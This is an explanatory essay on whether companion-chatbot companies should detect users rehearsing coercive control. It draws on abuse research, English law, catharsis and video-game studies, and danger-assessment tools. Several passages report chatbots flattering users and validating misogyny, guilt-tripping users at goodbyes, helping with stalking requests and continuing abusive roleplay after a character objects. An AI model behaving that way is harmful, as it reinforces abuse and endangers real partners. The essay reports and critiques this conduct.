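# Should AI Systems Detect and Respond to Users Rehearsing Coercive Control?

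## What coercive control is and how it appears in companion chats

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour, such as isolation, surveillance, rule-setting and threats, that takes away a partner's freedom. The term comes from research on domestic abuse, and the conduct has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are AI systems that people use for continuing personal relationships, often romantic ones. Some users set rules for an artificial partner, threaten it and punish it. Others ask a chatbot for help controlling a real partner.

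One question is whether chatbot companies should look for coercive control in private conversations, and what they should do if they find it. One difficulty is that rehearsal means practising controlling behaviour on a chatbot in a way that might carry over to a person, and whether it does is an open question. Another is that coercive control happens between two people over months or years, and a chat shows only what one of them types.

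### A pattern and not an incident

The most influential account of coercive control comes from Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker. In *Coercive Control* (2007), he recast abuse as a crime against liberty, committed by men who dictate how their partners dress, speak and work, or make them log what they eat. He defined coercion as "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular ...". Control is slower and covers "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". Together they produce a "condition of unfreedom", which the victim experiences as entrapment.

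Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, group Stark's tactics under the same two headings. Isolation, deprivation, exploitation and microregulation (rules for the small details of daily life) wear down the victim's independence, while violence and intimidation force compliance. Each abuser finds his own mix of tactics by trial and error on the person he knows most intimately, so no two cases look quite alike. The effect comes from how the tactics are combined and repeated more than from any particular act.

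Older practice missed this because it measured abuse by the harm in each separate assault. The American non-profit The Advocates for Human Rights (2012), summarising Stark's work, called this approach the "violence model". In Northumberland, Marianne Hester and Nicole Westmarland found in 2006 that more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse offences ended without a conviction or punishment for any crime. Many of the men were repeat offenders, but officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to be punished after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Stark and Hester (2019) add that abusive men in counselling also divide their violence into unconnected episodes, which lets them describe it as not that bad.

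Violence is common in coercive control, but Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps as many as a third of cases involve no notable violent incidents. One study they review covered 965 separated couples whom Arizona courts had ordered into mediation. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. The figure will not transfer to couples in general, because these couples were all in court disputes. But it explains why people who work on abuse treat control as a warning sign even without violence.

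Not all control in a marriage is coercive control. Jennifer Hardesty, Kimberly Crossman and colleagues interviewed divorcing mothers and found that the most common form was "constraint through commitment", in which one or both partners limited themselves or each other to keep a conventional marriage going. Only a minority described "constraint through force", in which a husband used the same conventions to take away his wife's liberty. The two could look much alike on a checklist of separate acts. Stark tied coercive control to inequality between the sexes, but Catherine Donovan and Hester surveyed 746 LGBT people in the UK and found it in same-sex relationships as well.

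### The English offence, and why a chatbot falls outside it

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offender must repeatedly or continuously behave in a controlling or coercive way towards someone to whom they are "personally connected" at the time. The behaviour must have a "serious effect" on the victim, and the offender must know that it will, or have information from which a reasonable person would know.

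People are personally connected if they are relatives, share parenthood of a child, are or have been married or in a civil partnership (or have agreed to be), or are or have been in an "intimate personal relationship". Since April 2023, the offence has covered former partners whether or not they live with the victim. The behaviour has a serious effect if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on "usual day-to-day activities". The Home Office's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), gives examples of such adverse effects, including seeing friends less, changing the route to work and living in fear of punishment.

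Ordinary couples also make decisions for each other, so prosecutors need a way to distinguish this from coercive control. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, gives a rule of thumb from the College of Policing. In an abusive relationship, one partner's decisions can become rules, and the other faces consequences for breaking them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the consequences followed, because the fear of them is just as powerful.

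Police recorded 4,246 coercive control offences in the year to March 2017 and 41,626 in the year to March 2022. Early on, between January 2016 and June 2017, only 666 of 3,937 arrests led to a charge, even though these cases had a living victim whom police could question.

If B is a chatbot, the offence has not been committed, because B must be "another person" and software is not a person in law.

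The requirement of a personal connection is also not met, though less obviously. The only category that could apply is an intimate personal relationship. Parliament did not define those words, so CPS lawyers read them in their ordinary sense. The couple need not live together or have sex; what matters most is whether the relationship is intimate. A devoted user might well say that his relationship with a chatbot is. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) considered the reverse case, a chatbot that manipulates its user, in *Invisible No More*, the first broad study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. They thought it unlikely, "and perhaps inappropriate", that the law should call such a relationship personal or intimate. Their reasoning also applies when the user controls the chatbot.

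The requirement of a serious effect is the hardest to meet. A character can say "I am frightened" twenty evenings in a row even though nobody fears violence, and it has no friends to give up or route to work to change. The requirement about A's knowledge also fails, since a reasonable person who knows he is typing to a program would not expect a serious effect on anybody. Even if someone suspected that language models have feelings, a model would still have to count as a "person".

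Cruelty to a chatbot, however severe, is not an offence under section 76, because the victim, B, must be a person. McGlynn and colleagues think that other English offences, on obscene publications and grossly offensive messages, could apply to some roleplays of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, although they consider prosecutions unlikely. Those offences would not help a platform judge whether the user is a danger to anyone.

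### What the user gets from a companion chatbot

The user does have a product that can play B convincingly. On Replika, the user chooses a relationship, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner. Character.AI and similar platforms let people write a character's personality, way of speaking and starting situation, and share the character with others. A user can therefore create a frightened or obedient partner before sending a message. Chub AI, a repository of such characters, has "domestic abuse" among its standard categories.

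Companion systems keep context from earlier sessions and adapt to the user over time, so a rule set on Monday can still govern the story on Friday. This gives the exchange the duration that distinguishes coercive control from a single insult.

Of these features, compliance most limits what a transcript can prove. Developers tune models on human approval, which teaches them to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This would be an obvious defect in a search tool, but in a companion it passes for support. McGlynn and colleagues point out that a companion that validates a harmful remark is doing what the product is designed to do. When a user typed "women are bitches", Replika answered "They sure are". Shannon Vallor, who teaches AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, told the news site Context in 2023 that users could make their personas more submissive or compliant,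 and called this "arguably an invitation to abuse".

Tolmie and colleagues hold that real victims of coercive control always resist, though sometimes covertly. A companion chatbot, by contrast, tends to continue whatever story the user has begun. When a scene escalates, the chatbot has therefore written some of the escalation, and the user's share is hard to separate out from the chat log.

In January 2022, the technology site Futurism reported that some Replika users were mistreating their AI girlfriends and posting about it on Reddit. Taylor (2022) covered the story for Fortune in *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it*. One man described insulting his AI girlfriend, pretending to hit her and pull her hair, and then returning to beg for forgiveness. Another user wrote that practising abuse in private "could potentially lead to abuse towards real humans",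 but also that taking out aggression on a chatbot was "infinitely better than abusing a real human". Most people on Reddit disapproved of the abuse. Taylor knew of no studies on its psychological effects.

The first man alternates between cruelty and remorse, a pattern also found in real abuse. *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse* cites Judith Herman's comparison of abused partners with hostages, which lists "intermittent reward" alongside terror, isolation and enforced dependency. But a man could have learned this pattern from a film as easily as from his own marriage.

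These accounts are dated and rest on a few posts by people who chose to boast, with no information about how any of them treated a real partner. Replika had about 7 million users at the time, and nobody counted how many behaved like this. The company has also changed the product, removing erotic roleplay in February 2023 and restoring it for some users a month later, after many had protested or left for rival apps. Still, the posts show that at least some users wanted this from a companion. The ambivalent user had already described the dispute that continues today. Vallor fears that habits of abuse will carry over into human relationships, while one man in Context's article credits his AI girlfriend with deepening his love for his human girlfriend.

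### Four types of chatbot violence

By March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues had distinguished four types of violence against women and girls according to the chatbot's role.

In chatbot-driven violence, the chatbot starts the abuse, for instance by pressing sexual messages on a user who has refused them. The authors also count coercive behaviour here, citing a Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 goodbyes on six companion platforms, in which 37% of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt. In chatbot-enabled violence, the user wants to harm a real person and gets advice, text or encouragement from the chatbot, as when a stalker asks for help. Chatbot-simulated violence is abusive roleplay that the user and chatbot write together. Chatbot-normalising violence covers replies that excuse abuse or agree with contempt for women, like the Replika answer above. The types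 overlap, and the authors expect to revise them.

McGlynn and colleagues designed their typology to show what the software does and what its makers are responsible for, and it sorts users poorly. Their study expressly excluded men's abuse of chatbots, and they set aside papers on it when cutting 2,345 search results to 16. The nearest label for a man who bullies a fictional girlfriend is chatbot-simulated violence, but the examples under that label are rape, incest and child sexual abuse, not curfews and punishments. They write that simulations can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse, but they present this as a risk and do not measure it. They cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual roleplay made up over 12% of queries, but that figure covers all sexual roleplay, whether or not it involved coercion.

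### Four sample conversations

Four invented conversations, A to D, make the problem concrete.

In conversation A, a man has created a girlfriend character on a companion app. Over several weeks he sets rules about whom the character may see and how quickly it must answer him. When it breaks one, he punishes it with silence or threats until it apologises. No real person appears in the chat. The pattern fits the College of Policing's rule of thumb almost exactly, since there are rules and consequences. The chat shows that the man knows the pattern and wants to act it out on these evenings, but not why. He may have no partner, be a novelist, have been treated like this by a partner, or do the same thing at home. Several of Stark's tactics can only be narrated in the chat, because a character has no money to withhold and no family to keep away. The character's readiness to apologise also doesn't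 show how he behaves when a woman refuses.

Conversation B has the same rules and punishments, but the character bears the name of the man's former partner and works where she works. The text suggests that he has a particular woman in mind as he writes a controlling story, and that he knows where to find her during the day. Her being a former partner matters because the Home Office counts separation as a significant risk factor and warns that control often intensifies afterwards. Nearly everyone knows where a former partner worked, so his knowing it is unremarkable, though putting it into this story is less so. If he did to her what he does to the character, section 76 could apply even though they live apart. While he only types and she knows nothing of it, there is no effect on her and no offence under that section. The chat does not establish whether she exists, whether he has contacted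 her since they parted, whether he means to, or whether he is venting anger he would never act on.

In conversation C, a man asks the chatbot, without any roleplay, for a message that will make his wife share her phone's location with him. If this is abuse, it is the chatbot-enabled type, but that is far from certain, because many couples share their locations by agreement and one request does not establish a pattern. Software that scores messages one at a time might not flag it. His words are the mildest of the three men's, but only his conversation shows a step towards a real person, who will receive what the chatbot writes. The CPS lists monitoring a partner through online tools as a controlling behaviour.

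His phrasing would not reveal much about whether he is controlling her. McGlynn and colleagues report tests in which requests for help with stalking got the same output whether the user spoke of affection or stated his intent openly. A controlling husband has every reason to write that he worries about his wife's safety, and he may believe it. Section 76 even provides a defence for a person who thought he was acting in his partner's best interests, provided that the behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances and did not make her fear violence. Without her account, the chat doesn't show whether she has already refused, what happens at home when she does, or whether this is one rule among many.

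In conversation D, a woman who has left a controlling husband plays his part. She types the things he used to say, gives the character her own old role, and sometimes rewrites its replies into the answers she never dared to give. The text looks like conversation A, or conversation B if she uses real names, but it may record abuse more exactly than either because she is quoting from memory what really happened to her. She may never explain this. The CPS reminds prosecutors that victims may be unaware of abuse or not ready to acknowledge it, and she has no obligation to explain herself to an app. Unless she does, nothing in the text shows that she is quoting her husband.

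## Does controlling a chatbot predict controlling a partner?

The man in conversation A sets rules for an invented girlfriend and punishes the character for breaking them. Whether his chats reveal anything about how he treats women depends on how aggression towards a stand-in relates to aggression towards a person. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly over punching bags and video games. Little of their evidence concerns chatbots, and most of it measures anger or aggression rather than control.

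### Four hypotheses

Under the practice hypothesis, roleplay teaches the behaviour. A man who punishes a character whenever it answers late gets used to punishing, and the apology that follows rewards him, so he becomes more willing to try the same thing at home. Under the release hypothesis, he works off the urge on the chatbot, which makes his partner safer. The Replika user who in 2022 preferred aggression against a chatbot to abuse of a human had a similar idea.

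Under the marker hypothesis, men who control their partners, or would like to, are more drawn to the roleplay than other men, but the roleplay doesn't change them. Alternatively, fantasy and conduct may be unrelated, in which case we can learn no more about a man from his chats than from the murder mysteries he owns.

| Hypothesis | If users did less of this roleplay, their partners would be | Users who do it, compared with users who don't, would be |
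|---|---|---|
| Practice | safer | more controlling at home |
| Release | in more danger | less controlling at home, unless they started out worse |
| Marker | no safer | more controlling at home |
| No relation | no safer | no more controlling at home |

A survey might find that men who bully their chatbots also bully their wives, but it could not show whether the practice or the marker hypothesis was right, because both have the same entry in the last column. Both hypotheses could also be right. Hera Hussain, who founded Chayn, a non-profit that works against gender-based violence, told Context in 2023 that giving someone "already likely to be abusive" a space to be more abusive reinforces the behaviour, which may then escalate.

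A company would have reason to respond differently if the roleplay is only a marker of coercive control than if it is a cause. Suppose that the roleplay changes nobody, but that men who do it are five times as likely as other men to control a partner. Detecting the roleplay could be worthwhile, because it could help identify men whose partners may need help, but banning it would protect no one. Now suppose that the roleplay raises a user's chance of controlling a partner from 5% to 6%, and that a million people do it. It would produce 10,000 additional controlling partners, which is a good reason to redesign the characters so that they object or end the scene. Detecting the roleplay would still be nearly worthless for finding dangerous users, since 94% of the people who do it would never control a partner.

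If the release hypothesis were true, a redesign could do harm by taking away the outlet, so it matters whether the hypothesis has any merit.

### Does venting help?

Catharsis is the idea that acting out aggression drains it away. Freud and Josef Breuer gave it its modern form in the 1890s. Brad Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, tested it on 600 students. Each wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with insulting marks, supposedly from another student. A third then hit a punching bag while looking at a photo of the supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. Afterwards the students played a reaction game in which they could blast the critic with noise, choosing how loud and how long.

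The students who had thought about the critic were the angriest and gave the worst blasts. Their anger was 0.31 standard deviations higher than that of the students who had sat still, and their aggression was 0.30 higher, which are small to moderate differences. Students who had hit the bag while thinking about fitness were between the two groups on aggression and did not differ significantly from either.

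If this finding carries over to chatbots at all, it is more worrying for conversation B than for conversation A. The man in B has given the character his former partner's name and workplace, so he is thinking about a real woman while he punishes the character, much as the first group of students had the critic's face in front of them. The man in A may have nobody in mind. But the noise blasts came within minutes of the punching, so the experiment can't show whether any effect lasted until the next day.

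Bushman describes venting as practising how to behave aggressively. If he is right, his result is evidence for the practice hypothesis as well as against release, but the wider literature supports only the case against release. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, lowered anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, changed them by 0.02, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09. On average, then, venting has almost no effect. This counts against the idea that abusive roleplay will protect partners, but it doesn't show that the roleplay makes men worse.

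Some users will sincerely report that shouting at a chatbot helps them. Players of violent video games say the same about their games, and *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* (2021) suggests that they mistake an improvement in their mood for a reduction in aggressive feelings. A man could likewise feel better after shouting at a chatbot without his wife being any safer.

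Some symbolic acts do get rid of anger. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, Kanaya and Kawai (2024) also insulted people about their writing, then asked them to write down what had happened and what they thought of it. Those who threw the paper away or shredded it stopped being angry, while those who kept it in a file on the desk did not. This gives the release hypothesis some support, though the participants disposed of a record of the insult rather than attacking a substitute for the person who insulted them. Using a companion app that stores past quarrels seems more like keeping the paper than throwing it away.

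A more basic reason to be careful with all of this research is that it measures anger and aggression, and coercive control doesn't require anger. A man may be calm when he checks his wife's phone every evening. If control is a settled way of running a relationship, calming him down or letting him vent would do little to change it, and research on anger could miss whatever effect roleplay has.

### The dispute over violent games

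Violent video games are a better comparison in some ways. Players act out violence over months or years in a fiction that responds to what they do. Researchers have followed large groups of young players over time, but they disagree about what they found.

A meta-analysis of violent video game play by Jay Hull and colleagues at Dartmouth College covered more than 17,000 participants. Hull says in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) that playing these games is clearly associated with later increases in physical aggression. The correlation was 0.078, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Violent play is therefore associated with about 0.6% of the variation in aggression, which is the square of the correlation.

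Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...*, reviewed much of the same research and found a correlation of 0.059 across 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They also scored each study on its methods, such as whether it used a standard measure of aggression and asked a parent as well as the child. Among studies that followed more good practices, the correlation fell to 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was higher, at 0.114, in papers whose literature reviews cited no evidence against their authors' views. If violent play slowly built up aggression, longer studies should have found larger effects, but they found slightly smaller ones.

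The two teams' overall figures are nearly the same, so part of the disagreement is about how large an effect has to be before it matters. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.10 as too small to matter in practice. They report that one of their peer reviewers wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another wanted about 0.2. Tobias Greitemeyer, in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019), accepts that the typical effect "is not large" and says this is why some studies miss it. For a platform with millions of users, even a tiny effect could be worth designing against if it were real, as in the example of the 10,000 partners. The strongest reason to doubt that the effect is real is its fall to 0.012 in the better studies, though that analysis was exploratory and so is less secure than the main result.

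These correlations are much more relevant to whether practice changes people than to the marker hypothesis. Most of the studies adjust for players' initial aggression because they were designed to test whether play changes people. Someone looking for a marker would omit that adjustment, because if boys who are already aggressive choose violent games, that choice is a sign of their aggression even if the games have no effect on them.

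There is a little evidence that more aggressive adolescents choose violent games. David Lacko and colleagues followed Czech adolescents from the age of 11 for two years and separated changes within each person from differences between people. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and rejected the team's conclusions. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) reply that both analyses found only selection effects, in which aggression leads to violent play and not the reverse. Yet they report that no pattern held consistently when they scored the violence in the games in other ways. So even after decades of research on games, the evidence that violent play is a marker of aggression is weak.

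Lacko and colleagues also criticize the theory that violent media teach aggression. They argue that its defenders have found ways to count positive, negative and null results as support, so nothing could refute it. People who worry about chatbots could make the same mistake. If a man who abuses a chatbot and then his wife has "rehearsed", and a man who abuses only the chatbot "has not escalated yet", no case can count against the claim that abusing a chatbot is rehearsal for abusing a partner.

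The outcomes studied also differ greatly from coercive control. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) summarises an American Psychological Association task force's review of studies of violent games from 2009 to 2013. The task force concluded that the games were associated with aggressive behaviour and reduced empathy, but found insufficient evidence of a link to delinquency or crime. A teenager who gets into more arguments scores higher on an aggression scale, but that score is a poor guide to whether he will later control whom his wife may see.

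### Fantasy, and how common it is

The hypothesis that fantasy and conduct are unrelated is based on the observation that most people who enjoy a violent story never do anything like it. Interviews with convicted offenders can't refute this hypothesis. They may show that many offenders fantasised about their crimes beforehand, but a researcher also has to know how many people had the same fantasies and harmed nobody. If there are enough of those people, the fantasy is a poor predictor of harm even when every offender had it.

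Hostile or explicit content seems to be common in companion chats. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) ran dialogues between users and chatbots through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as harassment, violence and sexual content. In 26.78% of dialogues, at least one score passed the threshold for extremely harmful content, and that share rose over time. Users usually introduced the content. The chatbots then went along with it in roughly 60–70% of cases when it was sexual or violent, and in about 45% when it was harassment.

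The share of users who write such content may differ from the quarter of dialogues that contain it, and the category includes both consensual erotica and threats. Still, if this content is so common, most people who write it are unlikely to be dangerous, and a platform that treated it as a warning sign would suspect a large share of its customers. A sustained pattern of rules, surveillance and punishment is narrower than "harmful content" and should be rarer, so it might be a better marker. But it would still include the woman in conversation D, who is quoting her husband.

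### From a chatbot to a person

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) directly tested whether people's treatment of an AI system affects how they treat a human afterwards. The researchers recruited 200 Americans who supervise other people at work and had them do two tasks with ChatGPT. They told some participants to praise its answers, some to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, some to express anger, and some to stay neutral. Each participant then had five minutes to answer an email from a subordinate called Jamie, who admitted forgetting a testing step before a product went out. The researchers banned AI help and hid an instruction in invisible white text that only a chatbot would follow, which caught 19 participants who broke the rule.

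In the 151 remaining emails, people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile to Jamie than people who had praised it, with average scores of 2.08 and 1.21. The gap is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, much larger than any effect in the research on games.

The experiment by Bernays and colleagues is less alarming than it looks. They report differences between the blame and praise groups but none between the blame and neutral groups, so praise may have made people kinder, and blame may have done little. They also report no effect among the people who had expressed anger, who are perhaps the closest to an abusive user. The participants were also following instructions, and people who have just been told to scold may assume that the researcher expects them to keep doing it. The experiment does show that the tone of a chat can affect the next message to a human, but it doesn't show whether that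 tone affects a marriage over several months.

McGlynn and colleagues think that chatbots could have a stronger effect than older media. A user of abusive roleplay writes the scene himself, and the system adapts it to him. In their view, this makes it feel more real than standard pornography and may make fantasy harder to separate from everyday life. They also point out that a character's refusal doesn't end the roleplay. When the writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on the app EVA AI, the character objected and shuddered, but the conversation continued. McGlynn and colleagues found the same problem in their case study of Character.AI, where the software appears to treat distress as part of the story.

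The best argument for the practice hypothesis is that a chatbot character rewards a controlling man every time, by apologising and promising to do better, and never corrects him by leaving. A real partner can walk out, ring her sister or call the police, and he learns from each of these that he has gone too far. Research on games doesn't address this argument, because enemies in a game don't apologise to the player or promise to do better. McGlynn and colleagues describe online communities where some users also gain status by trading abusive characters.

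But the chatbot's obedience could also make the practice useless, because real victims don't always give in. If abusers fit their tactics to one particular partner, as Tolmie and colleagues hold, an obedient character can't teach a user what his own partner fears. It might teach him that he is entitled to obedience, which would matter more than any tactic, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

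McGlynn and colleagues' own review of the research contains no test of the argument. They searched seven academic databases and ordinary search engines through January 2026. They kept 16 of 2,345 works, consisting of twelve academic studies and four policy reports. Only five of the academic studies were peer-reviewed, six were about Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. The review excluded papers on men's abuse of chatbots, so its statement that simulations rehearse abuse is a concern rather than a measured result.

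Most research on AI companion users has addressed other questions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined users' psychological well-being. It raises, but does not answer, the question of how repeated contact with an AI partner could shape what people expect of human relationships. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether companion users are aggressive towards their real partners.

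### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need two kinds of comparison, because a marker and a cause leave different traces.

To test the marker, researchers could recruit adults who use companion apps, live with a partner and consent to having their chats analysed. One group would be users who repeatedly set rules for a character and punish it. The comparison group would be users of the same app who spend as much time in romantic roleplay without doing this, matched for age and length of relationship. People who don't use companion apps would be a poor comparison group, because any difference might come from loneliness or heavy use of the app.

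Selecting people by what they type is important because their own labels are unreliable. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words.

Studies should measure the outcome by the partner's account of rules, isolation, surveillance and fear, on a standard scale of coercive control, rather than by the user's own answers. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants in two experiments (788 and 1,182 people) that researchers wanted to confirm that violent games cause aggression. Habitual players who heard this appeared less aggressive than those who heard that the researchers expected no effect. Men who enjoy bullying a chatbot would have just as much reason to protect their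 hobby by understating how they control their partners.

If the partners of the first group reported more control at the outset, the roleplay would be a marker of that control. To find out whether the roleplay or the control comes first, the researchers would have to measure both again later. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* (2025), a study of Chinese schoolchildren, recommends at least three rounds of measurement, since two are too few to track how two variables affect each other.

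Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether the roleplay changes how users treat their partners. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, had people play over a long period and tested their aggression, empathy and sexist attitudes before and after. It would be unethical to assign men to practise abusing a partner for months, but a company could take users who already roleplay this and randomly give half of them a version of the app in which the character refuses the punishment or ends the relationship. If the roleplay teaches control, the partners of that half should report less of it a year later than the partners of the other half. If the roleplay provides a release, they should report more. If there is no difference, either the marker hypothesis is right or the roleplay and the control are unrelated, and the first comparison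 would distinguish between those. The researchers would have to keep following users who left for a more obedient app, or the men most attached to the roleplay would be missing from the results.

The study would need about 2,200 couples, and more to allow for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, which is about the size of the disputed effect of games. It would also miss some of the worst cases, because a controlling man can forbid his partner to take part or tell her what to answer. He might also punish her if he found out what she had said, so interviewers would have to speak to her alone and have a safe way to reach her. Interviewing former partners could capture some of the missed cases. Users without a partner would provide no outcome data until they entered a relationship, which could take years.

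## What danger assessments ask, and what a chat cannot answer

Researchers have spent forty years working out which abused women are in the most danger. Much of that work went into danger assessments, structured sets of questions about a real relationship. Nurses, police officers and refuge workers use them to estimate the risk of serious or repeated violence. A company worried about the man in conversation B might hope to answer the same questions from his chats.

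### Campbell's Danger Assessment

The Danger Assessment is a specific form that the American nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed in 1985 to help abused women judge whether a partner might kill them. The woman answers it herself, usually with help from a nurse or a victims' advocate. She starts with a calendar of the past year, marking each date her partner hurt her and rating each incident from 1, for slaps or pushes that caused no injury or lasting pain, to 5, for the use of a weapon. The calendar helps her remember more accurately, and it can show her whether the attacks are becoming more frequent or more severe.

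She then answers a list of yes-or-no questions (15 in the original version). They include whether he has tried to choke her, whether there is a gun in the house, whether he has forced her to have sex and whether he threatens to kill her. Two come close to coercive control. One is whether he controls most or all of her daily activities, for instance by deciding who her friends are or when she can take the car. The other is whether he is violently and constantly jealous. Campbell warns her on the form that "we cannot predict what will happen in your case".

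Campbell, Webster and colleagues compared two groups of women from 11 US cities to find out which answers matter most (*Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, 2003). The first group was 220 women whose partners or former partners had physically abused them and later killed them. For each woman, the researchers interviewed a relative, friend or other person who had known the relationship well. The second group was 343 living women whom a partner had assaulted, or threatened with a weapon, in the past two years. The researchers found them by dialling random telephone numbers, and left out 13 women who had thought they could die of their injuries.

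*Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, by the same team (Campbell, Webster and colleagues), reports an odds ratio for each question. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of a "yes" were five times as high among the murdered women as among the others. The highest was 20.2, for a partner who had used a weapon or threatened the woman with one. Threats to kill her came next at 14.9, then attempts to choke her at 9.9 and violent jealousy at 9.2. Control of her daily activities had an odds ratio of 5.1, close to the 6.1 for a gun in the house.

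These risk factors overlap, because a man who threatens to kill his wife has often choked her as well. When the researchers allowed for that, access to a gun still multiplied the odds of being killed by about five and an earlier threat with a weapon by about three, but strangulation and stalking had no measurable separate effect. The result for strangulation is probably too low, because the informants for 71 of the 220 murdered women did not know whether the killer had ever choked the victim, and the researchers counted "don't know" as "no".

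The odds of a woman's death were highest when the man was highly controlling and the couple had separated. Compared with couples who had neither risk factor, the odds were about three times as high with either one alone and nine times as high with both, which is the product of the two separate increases. The men's threats explained part of this, but the odds with both factors were still four times as high after the researchers adjusted for threats and stalking. The former partner in conversation B would be in the group with both risk factors if she exists and he was highly controlling when they lived together.

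The Danger Assessment uses control as a warning sign of killing and is not designed to measure coercive control itself. On the original form, a woman who said yes only to the questions on control and jealousy would have scored 2, below the threshold of 4 for great risk. A woman whose husband decided where she went and what she spent but had never hit or threatened her could not have been in the study, although she could still be a victim of coercive control.

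The threshold of 4 was also crude. Although 83% of the murdered women scored at least 4, so did almost 40% of the other abused women. Campbell and her colleagues therefore expanded the form to 20 questions and weighted the answers based on the adjusted odds ratios. Scores now run from −3 to 37. A score below 8 means "variable danger", 8 to 13 "increased danger", 14 to 17 "severe danger" and 18 or more "extreme danger". Because the answers are weighted, a woman can reach the top band with far fewer than 18 yes answers.

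### How accurate it is

Researchers usually sum up the accuracy of such tools with the AUC, the chance that a tool scores a random person who later experiences the outcome above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide* (Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.916 for the weighted Danger Assessment. That is very high, but the test was easier than the one a nurse faces. It compared women whose partners had killed or tried to kill them with other abused women, and everyone who answered the questions already knew the outcome. The AUC was 0.862 among women who had previously been in touch with the police, a health service or a victims' service, the group most likely to fill in the form.

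A fairer test is to ask the questions first and then see who is assaulted again. Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005), in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study*, interviewed 1,307 women who had sought help in New York and Los Angeles through family courts, emergency calls, shelters and hospitals. They interviewed 782 again six to twelve months later. The Danger Assessment had an AUC of 0.64 for predicting any new assault and 0.67 for a severe one. Of the women in the lowest risk band, 16% had been assaulted again, compared with 44% in the highest.

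Part of the shortfall arises because some women avoided an assault after being warned. Women in the highest risk band were more than five times as likely as those in the lowest to have gone somewhere their abuser could not find them. If this prevented an attack, a correct prediction was counted as an error. But when the researchers adjusted for such precautions, the AUC rose only to 0.67 for any assault and 0.69 for severe assault.

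A tool designed to predict killings may also be worse at predicting non-fatal assaults. This can't be the whole explanation either, because a later study of attempted killings, which Garcia-Vergara and colleagues also review, put the AUC at about 0.70. For someone using the form today, an AUC of around 0.7 is a better guide than 0.916.

Roehl and colleagues also asked each woman how likely her abuser was to hurt her in the next year. The women's estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, and on many of the study's tests they ranked second to the Danger Assessment and ahead of three longer questionnaires. A platform reading a man's chats would not have the woman's estimate.

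### SARA, ODARA and DASH

Professionals use the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) to assess offenders, for example before a trial or on release from prison. They rate 20 items on the offender's criminal record, life and mental health, past violence towards partners and latest offence. The manual recommends interviewing both the offender and the victim, and reviewing police and clinical records. The assessor then judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

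*Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment from samples of people* (Allard, Higgs and Slight, 2024) reviewed 22 studies of people who had already been violent to a partner. SARA's AUCs for predicting repeat partner violence ranged from below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, to 0.74, with a weighted summary of 0.63. Although SARA was designed for partner violence, it was better at predicting whether a man would commit any crime, with a summary AUC of 0.72.

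Most of those studies looked for new violence in police or court records, which miss a lot. In the study by Roehl and colleagues, they captured only 18% of the repeat assaults that the women reported. If nobody calls the police, a correct prediction that a man will be violent is counted as an error, so SARA's true accuracy may be higher than 0.63. But one study in the review asked partners what had happened, and its AUC was 0.64.

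The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, or ODARA, needs less judgement. It is a short checklist that Canadian researchers built from police files on men who had assaulted a partner, to predict whether they would assault a partner again. The person completing it adds up the items and reads the risk from the total. Allard and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.74 between ODARA and SARA scores, so the two tools often agree about which men are dangerous, but far from always. This agreement doesn't show that either tool is right, because both draw on much the same police records.

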